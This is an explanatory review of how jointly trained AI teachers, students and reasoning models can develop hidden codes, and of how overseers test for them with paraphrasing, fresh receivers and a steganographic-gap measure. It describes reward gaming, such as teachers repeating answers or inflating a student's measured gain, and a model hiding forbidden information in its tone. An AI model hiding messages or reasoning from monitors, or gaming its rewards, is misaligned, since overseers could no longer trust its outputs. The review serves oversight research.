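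### Strange images that taught new learners

Training material can be unreadable without containing a private code. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator network to produce images for teaching other networks. In each round, a learner trained on the generated images for a few steps and was then tested on real ones. The gradient of its test loss passed back through the learner's whole training, into the images and then into the generator. Thrush and colleagues had to turn their metagradients into rewards because a gradient can't pass through words in this way.

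Such and colleagues used a new learner for each round, with random starting weights and a design drawn from a fixed set. The generator therefore couldn't rely on the peculiarities of any single learner, unlike a generator whose learner always starts from the same weights.

On handwritten digits, new learners became more accurate after 32 training steps on the invented images than after 32 steps on real ones. The invented images were often recognisable as digits but didn't look realistic. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the invented images were unrecognisable, but learners again improved faster on them than on real photographs. The images also worked for network designs that the generator had not trained with.

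The purpose was to compare many possible network designs using little computation. After 128 steps of training on the invented images, the better half of the candidates ranked in roughly the right order of quality. This ranking was about as accurate as one based on three passes through the real photographs, and took around a ninth of the computation. Such and colleagues did not expect the invented images to replace real data for long training, because they had optimised the images for quick results.

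The grouping and order of the images also mattered. The generator taught best when it controlled both, and worst when it drew images at random. Inspecting the images one by one would not reveal what their grouping and order contributed.

The learners did well on real digits they had not trained on, so they had learned something useful about digits. The images may still exploit quirks that most image networks share. Such and colleagues note that this resembles earlier work in which unrecognisable pictures fooled image classifiers. They suggest that the images might look more natural if artificial networks worked more like brains, but speculate that people might learn quickly from unrecognisable pictures too.

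## How a hidden channel could inflate a student's measured improvement

A designer who wants a network to teach well can reward it for how much its student improves:

R = A_after − A_before

Here A_before and A_after are the student's accuracy on a test before and after it trains on the teacher's material. If the student's accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the teacher receives a reward of 0.10. Before the current systems, *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) used a student's learning progress to shape the reward of a teacher that adjusted the student's training.

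*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains language models as maths tutors, concludes that learning gain is the right objective but not sufficient by itself. Whether this reward favours teaching a student or just telling it the answer depends on how the designer measures learning. A hidden code would let the tutor tell the student the answer while appearing to teach. Researchers working on the systems below have reported several shortcuts, but no code of this kind.

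### Rewards that require training the student

SOAR comes closest to using the formula as written. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, started both teacher and student from the same small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They collected competition maths problems that this model had failed in all 128 attempts and split them at random into a training half and a test half. Each round has five steps:

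1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 maths problems with answers.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems drawn from the training half.
4. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the student's accuracy before training.
5. The program discards the copies, and the student returns to its earlier state.

As an exception to the last step, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new starting student when the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion and saw at most four in a run of up to 200 rounds.

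The teacher never sees the hard problems, only its rewards. In early trials, the researchers gave the teacher sample questions to work from, but it often copied them, so they stopped providing any.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used one model as both teacher and student. The model read a passage and wrote several sets of notes on it. For each set, a copy of the model trained on the notes and then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The model was rewarded for the set that most improved the copy's accuracy.

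The program discards the trained copy but keeps the model, which it trains to write more notes like the successful ones before the next round. The same weights are used both to write the notes and to learn from them, so training the model to write notes also changes the model that learns from them. After two rounds of 50 passages each, training on the model's notes gave an accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for notes written before this training and 32.7% with no notes.

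In a second task, the model had to solve visual puzzles, and the reward depended on a held-out example of each puzzle. The model could only choose settings, such as the learning rate and whether to rotate the training examples. These choices can carry much less hidden information than free text.

Zweiger and colleagues discuss forgetting, computing demands and the need for ready-made test questions as limitations, but not gaming. They suggest that the model could write its own test questions, which would remove the need for ready-made ones. But a model that writes both the lesson and the test can raise its score by asking whatever the lesson made easy.

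### Rewards that estimate the benefit

Training a student for every reward is slow, so other systems use a substitute. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, a paper from the company Sakana AI, gave the teacher each problem together with its solution and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. A frozen student then reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward is

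r = r_SS − λ · r_KL

The term r_SS is high when the student gives the correct solution a high probability. The penalty r_KL is high when the explanation contains steps that the student would give a low probability based on the problem alone. The student has no scores from before and after a lesson to compare, because it doesn't train while the teacher is learning.

To see what the penalty contributed, Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without it. This teacher learned to repeat the solution and present it as an explanation. Repetition makes the solution more probable straight away, but it doesn't show a student how to solve anything else. New students trained on these explanations averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, below the 39.2% that the model had scored before training. Explanations from a teacher trained with the full reward raised the average to 49.5%.

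In this case, the teacher earned its reward while making its students worse. The problem was easy to spot because the explanation and the solution were the same text. The frozen student could not develop a code with the teacher, and Cetin and colleagues left training the two together for future work. Their explanations also raised a much larger student's average from 53.2% to 73.2%, although the reward had come from a small student. Both students were Qwen models, but the benefit evidently didn't depend on one particular set of weights.

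*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write instructions for a larger model, which then writes question-and-answer pairs. The reward for a pair estimates how much it would help a target model, the student here, on a set of validation questions. OPTIMSYN computes this estimate by comparing gradients, much as in the one-step formula for dataset policy gradients, instead of retraining the student for each pair.

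For medicine, Fan and colleagues took their validation questions from the official test split of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and they also report results on MedQA. The questions that shaped the reward may therefore overlap with those used to measure the student's improvement. They ran leakage checks for text shared with benchmarks, but a search for matching text can't detect information that entered through the reward.

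The results show no obvious inflation. The target gained 7.3 points on MedQA, compared with 11.0 on the health questions in MMLU-Pro and 14.8 on PubMedQA, which tests understanding of medical research. If the reward had leaked many MedQA answers, the MedQA gain would probably have been the largest.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, avoided test scores altogether. They trained a model to write questions on which a frozen student and a stronger frozen teacher disagree in a useful way. The student answers each question, and every token of its answer earns

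s = min(δ / δ_ref, 1) · ω

where δ measures how much the two models disagree about that token and δ_ref is a fixed reference level. The factor ω is the probability that the teacher gives to the tokens the student already considers most likely. If the disagreement reaches the reference level, the token scores 0.9 when ω is 0.9 and only 0.1 when ω is 0.1.

Sun and colleagues expected that the model could inflate this reward by writing questions that lead to very long answers, which collect more points, or by repeatedly writing the same kind of question. They added penalties for both, though they acknowledge that some incentive for length remains. After this stage, the original student trained on the questions. In one pairing, it averaged 46.2% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the questions came from an untrained writer. The reward involves no test score, so the writer can't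 learn anything about a test's answers from it.

### A hypothetical leak of 60 answers

Suppose a teacher and student have trained together long enough to share a code, and the teacher's reward depends on the student's score on a fixed test of 200 four-option questions. The numbers are invented. The student starts with 80 correct answers, or 40%, and honest teaching would raise that to 100, or 50%.

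The material also carries the answers to 60 of the questions in code. Identifying one of four options takes two bits, so the hidden message is 120 bits long. The student now answers those 60 questions correctly, along with half of the other 140:

(60 + 70) / 200 = 65%

The student's measured improvement is 25 points, of which 10 are real. The 60 leaked answers add only 15 points because the student would have got half of them right anyway if taught without the leak.

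A 120-bit message is easy to hide in the choice of wording, since 64 maths problems with four equally natural wordings each can carry 128 bits. It is harder to make training on a particular wording change the student's answer to a particular test question. None of the experiments described so far produced a complete code of this kind, but they did produce parts of it separately. Milli's jointly trained pairs developed private codes, and Thrush and colleagues used mostly ordinary-looking text to write a chosen pattern into a model's weights.

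Training the pair together on measured improvement also favors sending answers through the lesson material over storing them in the student's starting weights. Stored answers would raise the scores both before and after the lesson and cancel out, while answers sent with the lesson would raise only the score after it.

### Learning the answers from total scores

The teacher has to get the answers from somewhere. It could have access to them, as Cetin's teacher had access to solutions, or it could be capable enough to solve the questions. If all it receives is the student's total score after each round, it can still learn about the answers by varying the material and seeing what happens, but only slowly. A 200-question test has 201 possible scores, so one score conveys at most

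log₂(201) ≈ 7.7 bits

Learning 120 bits therefore takes at least 16 rounds.

That minimum assumes every score is equally likely. If the student always got between 95 and 105 questions right, only 11 scores would be possible, each conveying at most 3.5 bits, and the minimum would rise to 35 rounds. In practice, the student would probably need far more rounds, because scores also vary by chance and reinforcement learning uses the information in them inefficiently.

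A reward calculated from gradients could carry much more information. OptimSyn uses the answers to the validation questions to score each question-and-answer pair separately. The 16-round minimum doesn't apply to such a system.

### Giving the material to a fresh student

One way to check the gain is to give the same material to a fresh student, one that has never trained with this teacher:

partner-dependent gain = original student's gain − fresh student's gain

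In the example, the fresh student can't read the code, so it improves from 40% to 50%. The partner-dependent gain is 25 − 10 = 15 points. Testing the original student on 200 new questions of the same difficulty also gives 15 points, because the leaked answers don't apply to the new questions and its score falls to 50%.

For a fair comparison, the two students need the same starting ability and the same training procedure. Using several fresh students also helps, because results vary between training runs. A score near 50% on a new set of 200 questions typically shifts by about 3.5 points by chance, so chance could easily explain a 3-point difference between the students but is unlikely to explain a 15-point one.

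A partner-dependent gain can also occur without a hidden channel. A lesson on integration may help the original student more than a fresh one because only the original student had an earlier lesson on differentiation. New questions help separate the two explanations, because a student that has learned integration will also do better on those.

Sundaram and colleagues ran something close to this comparison. They saved the problem sets that had led to promotions and used them to train fresh copies of the original model. They measured how many problems in the test half each student solved at least once in 32 attempts. The table shows each group's lead over students trained only on the hard problems.

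| Benchmark | Promoted students | Fresh students |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.5 points | 9.3 points |
| HARP | 3.6 points | 4.2 points |

The fresh students did at least as well as the promoted students, so there is no sign of a partner-dependent gain. But the fresh students also trained on the real hard problems in the training half, while the promoted students had trained only on the teacher's problems. This extra practice could have masked a small partner-dependent gain.

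There is better evidence that the improvement was real. Both groups were tested on problems that played no part in the teacher's reward. The problem sets developed for MATH also raised fresh students' scores on OlympiadBench, a separate collection of competition problems, by 6 points, and the sets developed for HARP raised them by 3.

Frequent mistakes in a teacher's solutions may be poor evidence of a hidden code, although they would have looked suspicious to an overseer here. Only 32.8% of the saved problems had a fully correct solution, as judged by another language model. A teacher rewarded for problems of moderate difficulty wrote correct solutions 55% of the time, but its students learned less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a coherent question matters more than a correct answer for a student that has stopped improving.

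### Lowering the starting score

Measured improvement also rises if the first score falls. Suppose the student could score 40% before the lesson but scores 25%, the score expected from guessing. After the lesson it performs normally and scores 50%. The measured improvement is again 25 points, although the student's ability has again improved by only 10.

This route requires far less hidden information than a leak. The student only has to respond differently before and after the lesson, which takes a single bit, and the teacher doesn't need to know any of the answers.

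However, training favors such a student only if the student's own reward is the difference between the two scores. If its reward is accuracy on both tests, it loses 15 points by dropping from 40% to 25% on the first. If only the second test counts, the drop does not affect its reward.

None of the systems described here trains its student on the difference between its scores before and after training. SOAR rewards its student for answering the teacher's problems correctly. The starting score also cancels out of the teacher's training, because that training compares the four problem sets within a round. If the students trained on those sets score 6%, 5%, 4% and 5% after starting at 4%, the teacher's rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 1 points. If they had started at 2%, the rewards would be 4, 3, 2 and 3 points, but the differences between the sets would be the same. The starting score still affects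 when a promotion happens.

SEAL comes closer, because the same model is rewarded for improvement and tested. But its training rule treats the reward as a fixed number and only makes the successful notes more likely. No step adjusts the weights to lower the first score.

If the same student carried over from round to round, a teacher could also lower its starting score by damaging it in one round and repairing it in the next. If every round counts in full, this gains nothing, because a drop from 40% to 30% counts as −10 and the recovery counts as +10. It would increase the total only if the system ignored the losses.

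Testing the student on new questions may not reveal that its starting score was lowered, because it can underperform on those too. Comparing it with the fresh student reveals the problem, since the fresh student starts at 40% and gains only 10 points.

### Obstacles to collusion

Several features of current systems make a leak unlikely. SOAR's student keeps its changes only after a promotion, so the pair has at most four chances to build on an earlier convention. The student models in Cetin's and Sun's systems stay frozen while the teacher or question writer learns, so they never adapt to a code.

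Keeping the test private also helps. On MATH, SOAR draws 64 of 359 hard problems in each round, so any one problem counts in only about 18% of rounds. Even if the teacher found a way to convey the answers to these problems, they wouldn't help on the test half, where the published results come from. An inflated reward could still cause harm inside the system, for example by promoting a student that hadn't improved.

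Feedback also takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) rebuilt SOAR for comparison and needed 16 training runs and 17 tests per round. Twenty rounds took 109 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, a processor used for training). Sundaram and colleagues used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours per run. *GASP* (2026) adds that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the target questions are extremely hard, which would make a weak code difficult to discover.

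The amount of compute required is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, though. Each round of SOAR produces four rewards, so the theoretical minimum of 16 scores in the example would take only four rounds, or about 22 GPU-hours at CompassPlay's rate. Researchers are also working to reduce the compute needed for feedback, which is the purpose of OptimSyn's estimates.

Perhaps the best reason to expect honest teaching is that it is easier than leaking answers. A lesson on one method can help the student with dozens of questions, while a leaked answer helps with only one. A hidden code also brings no reward until the student can read it, so the reward has little to reinforce at the start of training.

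The advantage of honest teaching could shrink as honest progress slows. A student at 50% can gain another 5 points through better teaching or by receiving the answers to 20 questions, which take 40 bits to send. A teacher also doesn't always find honest teaching first. In Cetin's experiment, repeating the solution was easier.

Measured improvement nevertheless seems harder to game than rewards that take less computation. When Sundaram and colleagues rewarded teachers for problems of moderate difficulty, their measure of the problems' variety fell from 34.9 to 10.8. One of the three teachers trained this way produced students that made little or no progress. Teachers rewarded for improvement kept nearly all of the variety in their problems, and their students' results were more consistent.

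### When a fresh student is fooled as well

The fresh student in these comparisons is usually a new copy of the same base model, as in SOAR. A signal that depends on that model's weights will affect the new copy too, as happens in subliminal learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* warns of a related problem, that a tutor trained with one frozen student may overfit to that student's mistakes.

A fresh copy also benefits if the material gives the answers openly or repeats the test questions. If there is enough material, the copy may also learn the code from the examples, just as a new evaluator could learn that a comma means "positive".

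A student's score could also rise because its base model has already seen the test's answers and a lesson helps it recall them. Every copy of that model would have the same memorized answers. Sundaram and colleagues found that the Llama model solved 60% of MATH's official training problems but only 37% of its official test problems. They suspected that it had seen some of the training problems before, so they took their hard problems from the official test split.

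Testing with new questions can reveal many of these cases. The table uses hypothetical numbers to show the results of the two checks for a student with a true starting score of 40% and a measured improvement of 25 points.

| Cause of the 25-point gain | Fresh copy's gain on the same test | Original student's gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest teaching that suits any student | 25 | 25 |
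| Honest teaching that suits only this student | 10 | 25 |
| 60 answers in a private code | 10 | 10 |
| 60 answers in a form any copy can use | 25 | 10 |
| A starting score lowered to 25% | 10 | 25 |

A lowered starting score and a lesson that suits only one student give the same pattern of gains, but the final scores on the new questions differ. The student with the lowered start ends at 50%, while the student the lesson suits ends at 65%.

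Both checks can also fail together. Suppose the correct option on this kind of test is often the longest. Material that teaches students to pick the longest option would help a fresh copy as much as the original student, and it would keep working on new questions written in the same style. The extra points would disappear only on a test without that flaw, such as one where students write their own answers.

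## What the cases share, and how a hidden channel can be found or prevented

In the teaching case, researchers can train a fresh student on the same material and ask it new questions. They have run similar checks on many other pairs of networks. What these checks can find depends on where the code is, which differs a good deal between cases. In the table, "gradient" means that training adjusted the sender using the effect of every part of the message on the loss. "Reward" means that training usually adjusted it using one number for the whole message.

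| Case | What learns | Feedback to the sender | Room in the message | What the overseer checks | What exposed the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to maps (CycleGAN) | Both networks, plus discriminators | Gradient | 196,608 pixel values | Whether the map looks real | Details missing from the map came back, and faint noise destroyed them |
| Agents with invented symbols | Both | Reward | Two replies, with 4 to 64 symbols to choose from | The shared score | New objects, and listing what each symbol meant |
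| French to English to German | Both | Reward | One English sentence | The German | Comparing the English with a human translation |
| Selected words or pixels | Both | Gradient or reward | The choice of items | The items and the accuracy | An independent evaluator |
| Descriptions of activations | Both | Reward | Up to about 500 tokens | Readability and FVE | A new reconstructor, in an artificial setting |
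| Teacher choosing examples | Both | Gradient | Two examples | The student's guess | Comparison with the examples a person would choose |
| Number lists | Student only | None | 10,000 lists | Whether anything but numbers appears | Questions to the student |
| Paraphrases that put a pattern into GPT-2 | Generator; GPT-2 restarts every round | Reward for each text | 98,304 texts a round | Whether they read like paraphrases | A plot of the changed weights |
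| Teacher rewarded for improvement (SOAR) | Teacher; the student rarely keeps its changes | Reward | 64 maths problems | The student's gain | No code found |

These cases aren't a random sample. Researchers tend to publish the codes they find, so the table can't show how often joint training produces one.

Hidden codes formed both when gradients passed between the networks and when the networks were trained with rewards. Blocking the gradient therefore doesn't prevent the codes, though it may make them coarser. CycleGAN's first generator gets a separate correction for every value in a map, and its code was too faint to see. The agents that used invented symbols got one number per game as their reward, and their codes were much coarser. The paraphrases for GPT-2 are an exception among the reward-trained cases, because the researchers calculated those rewards from gradients.

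### Four conditions that favour a code

A hidden channel is most useful when the receiver needs something that the visible message doesn't supply. A map leaves out the dots on a roof, but the cycle loss is lowest when the photo reconstructed from the map includes them. The CycleGAN that hid the positions of cell nuclei in microscope images fits this condition least well, because the images had plenty of room to show the positions. So it may be enough that the score rewards the receiver's success and nothing rewards making the information visible to people.

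Spare capacity helps too, though the symbol game in which the answerer had only four symbols fits this pattern worst. Two replies allowed 4 × 4 = 16 messages, exactly as many as there were pairs of values to report, so the agents had no spare capacity. Their symbols still had arbitrary meanings that a person could learn only from a dictionary. Spare capacity therefore seems to matter for hiding a code inside an ordinary message, and much less for having a private code at all.

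The third condition is a partner network that adapts, like CycleGAN's second generator. The number-list case fits this condition least well, because the teacher and student never trained together. Shared starting weights usually made adaptation unnecessary.

The fourth condition is a check on appearance alone, such as the discriminator's check on CycleGAN's maps. The jointly trained teacher that chose examples fits this condition least well, because its loss did not measure how the examples looked. The teacher and student still developed what seems to be a private code, and the examples were visibly strange. A check on appearance therefore seems to affect what a code looks like more than whether one forms.

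Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a code. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders come close to meeting them: an activation can hold more information than a description conveys, 500 tokens leave plenty of room for a code, both networks adapt, and the penalty on unusual text doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a code. They credit this to the supervised start, though their tests may have missed one.

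### What a test result can prove

An overseer can test for a hidden code by altering a message while keeping its visible meaning, for example by adding faint noise to a map or paraphrasing a description. If the receiver then does worse, the change may have removed a code, damaged useful content or made the input unfamiliar. If the receiver does just as well, a code may remain in whatever the change did not affect, such as the meaning of a text.

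Anwar and colleagues measured both problems by planting six known codes in summaries of loan applications. A model trained to read each code predicted every decision correctly from the original summaries. A mild paraphrase disabled only one of the six codes. A more aggressive paraphrase disrupted four but barely affected the two carried by the meaning. It also distorted facts in 16% of the summaries checked, in one case turning yearly expenses into monthly ones. When the researchers applied it to summaries with no code, an ordinary reader's accuracy on applications that should be rejected fell from 67% to 59%, a drop that someone expecting a code could have mistaken for evidence of one.

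Anthropic used a paraphrasing test on Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether its reasoning depended on a hidden code. In this test, another model paraphrases correct reasoning written by the trained model. Researchers then train one copy of the original base model on the reasoning as written and another on the paraphrases. If both copies perform equally well, the reasoning supposedly didn't depend on a code. Anwar and colleagues object that the copies would also match if the code survived paraphrasing, or if neither copy managed to learn it. A difference in performance is ambiguous too, because the paraphrases may have lost real reasoning steps. However, Anwar and colleagues deliberately planted the codes in their own experiment, and codes that emerge in training may be messier and easier to disrupt, so the experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail as a test but not how often it does.

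Giving the message to a separately trained receiver is a more direct test of privacy. If the new receiver does worse than the original, the original may have a code that the new one lacks. The comparison is valid only if the two receivers are equally capable, so the test needs a control, such as Dingeto's check that true claims still affected the new reconstructor.

A test with a newcomer can mislead in the same ways as one with a fresh student. For instance, the newcomer may do as well as the original receiver because the two are similar, so a close relative of the receiver is a poor choice. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Outside readers based on GPT-4.1 did better relative to the trained model than readers based on GPT-5, a newer model. The researchers suggest that the GPT-4.1 readers shared tendencies with the writer,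 though GPT-5's stricter guardrails may also have contributed.

People don't have that disadvantage, and they are usually the ones an overseer is trying to protect. If people can do the task using the message, it must contain evidence they can understand. But the receiver may be using something else in the same message, so this test misses any code that accompanies readable content. It is also hard to interpret the result when people fail, because they may misread sensible examples if they expect a different kind of concept. Many seem to have done so in the line task of Milli and colleagues.

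Testing the pair on new objects or questions can expose a code that works like a catalogue of the old ones. If the score drops, what the networks learned was tied to the material they were trained on. Ordinary memorisation has the same effect, so a drop doesn't prove that a code exists. The test also misses codes that follow a general rule. A comma that means "positive" works just as well on new beer reviews as on old ones, so that case needed the independent evaluator.

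### What a reader can get out of a message

A message can contain information that most receivers can't extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, these messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they're useless to anyone else.

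Their solution is to define information relative to a family V of prediction programs, which stands for what a particular reader is able to do. Each program f sees the message m and gives a probability to every possible content y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any program in the family can achieve:

H_V(y | m) = lowest average of −log f[m](y), over all f in V

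Usable information is the amount by which the message reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(m → y) = H_V(y | no message) − H_V(y | m)

Suppose a message identifies one of eight equally common concepts. Without the message, every reader has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. The trained receiver decodes it perfectly, so the receiver's usable information is 3 bits. An outsider who can narrow each message down to two equally likely concepts still has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the outsider's usable information is 2 bits. An outsider who can't interpret the message at all has 0 bits of usable information. The value can't be negative, because the definition requires the family to include programs that ignore the message.

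If V contains every possible program, this is Shannon's measure again. For smaller families, decrypting a message can make much more of it usable, even though processing a message can't add information in Shannon's sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about the internal representations of neural networks, which can hold a lot of total information but little that a given reader can use if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

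Xu and colleagues show that for readers limited to linear prediction with a fixed spread of errors, usable information equals the fraction of variance explained (FVE) multiplied by the total variance. The same algebra applies to a nonlinear reader such as the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder. Its FVE therefore measures how much that one trained reader extracts from the description, and a high value doesn't show that any other reader could extract as much.

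Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error that typically halves when there is four times as much data, provided that the family of programs isn't too complex and its penalties are bounded. The proof assumes that the estimate uses the program in the family that performs best on the sample, but with large language models, nobody can be sure of having found that program.

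### The gap between partner and outsider

The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues compares two such quantities, but replaces the logarithm with any score the overseer cares about, such as accuracy. On the loan summaries, the gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across all six planted codes, including the two that survived both paraphrasers.

One of the largest gaps between the receiver's accuracy and the outsider's was partly due to writing style. The outsider had learned from short summaries in bullet points, but the coded summaries were long and cautious. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which cut the gap from about 52 percentage points to 35. In general, researchers will overstate a code if they underestimate what the outsider can do, and miss one if they underestimate the receiver.

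A weak outsider can produce a gap even when there is no code, so it helps to try several outsiders. A gap that remains with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. A weak outsider can also shrink the gap or make it negative, which could hide a real code. In one experiment, the gap was negative because a small Qwen model started from a lower accuracy than the larger model and gained more from the larger model's plainly written reasoning.

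The overseer also has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues tested partly enciphered reasoning and found almost no gap when the task was to predict the final answer, because the numbers were still readable, but a large gap when the task was to detect whether the model had mentioned being tested. They prove that no finite list of such tasks can rule out every code, and that the gap can be zero if the test leaves out some circumstance the receiver would meet in actual use. The method works only if the overseer can replay the message to both readers, observe their responses safely, and expect any effect to appear during the test.

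The measure misses some hidden channels. In another loan experiment, a model wrote a summary of each application and then predicted the decision from it. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality. The model lost reward for mentioning nationality, and it learned to convey the outcome through its tone. An untrained copy of the model predicted the decisions from these summaries about as accurately as the trained one, at 88%, so the gap wasn't positive. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the channel was public. It would still have been hidden from an overseer who took the summaries for neutral descriptions.

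### What prevention costs

Freezing one partner takes little extra work. Milli and colleagues suggest that human teaching is easy to interpret partly because people can't optimise themselves jointly, and freezing the student limits networks in a similar way. But the pair loses any improvement that would have come from adapting to each other, which for the two translators was about a quarter of the gain in the German score. The fluency and picture rewards avoided this loss, but they required two more scoring programs and a picture for every caption.

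Rotating partners should make it harder for a network to rely on one partner's peculiarities, but it requires training or storing more networks. This was manageable for the small learners in Generative Teaching Networks. Large language models are too expensive to train from scratch each time, and fresh copies of one model share the same weights, which helps lists of numbers pass on a preference. A designer would need several separately trained models as partners, and few suitable ones are available.

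Anwar and colleagues describe tandem training, a 2025 variation that uses fewer resources and applies to a single model's reasoning. A frozen, weaker model writes some of the tokens while the stronger model learns. The stronger model is rewarded only if the shared reasoning still works, so training favors text that the weaker model can continue. This lowers the stronger model's performance, though it still does better than the weaker model.

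Narrowing the message takes almost no extra computation, but it can backfire. It helped make invented symbols easier to interpret, while in explanations it favoured a lone comma over an honest reason. A tight limit seems to help only when the readable message is also the shortest one that works. It can also remove useful content, as the frequency filter did.

A designer can address the cause of hiding by giving the missing information its own channel. The fourth image channel that Chu and colleagues proposed would add 65,536 values to a map of 256 by 256 pixels. At one byte each, these would take up a third as much space as the raw photograph, probably enough for a good compressed copy. Chu and colleagues hoped the channel would also make the translator less vulnerable to adversarial examples, because the second generator would no longer need to amplify faint signals. The designer would then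 have an extra channel to inspect and limit, as with StegoGAN.

Starting with supervised training requires many example messages, and the networks can learn the flaws in them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that starting from Claude's summaries inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The benefit of supervised training also has to last through joint training, and this may require penalizing the networks for moving away from their supervised starting point.

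Stopping after the supervised stage would avoid joint training. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this would have left FVE at 0.38 instead of 0.71, but saved a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Usefulness might fall less than FVE does. One test measured whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations contained the information needed to classify a text. Joint training raised accuracy on that test only from 83% to 86%, though scores on some other tests improved more.

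Some of the loss in readability may be avoidable without lowering FVE. The reward for the descriptions used a logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing the logarithm gave substantially better writing at the same FVE, though training took longer to reach that FVE and scores on one set of tests fell slightly.

Another option is to leave the code in place and translate it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite coded reasoning so that an outsider could use it, with a penalty if the rewriting changed the original receiver's answer. This nearly eliminated the gap, but a rewriter trained without the gap in its reward did not. The method needs a trusted outsider and a task with known answers. It was tested only on working out whether a coin ended up heads or tails, with a handful of codewords, and a richer code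 might be much harder to translate.
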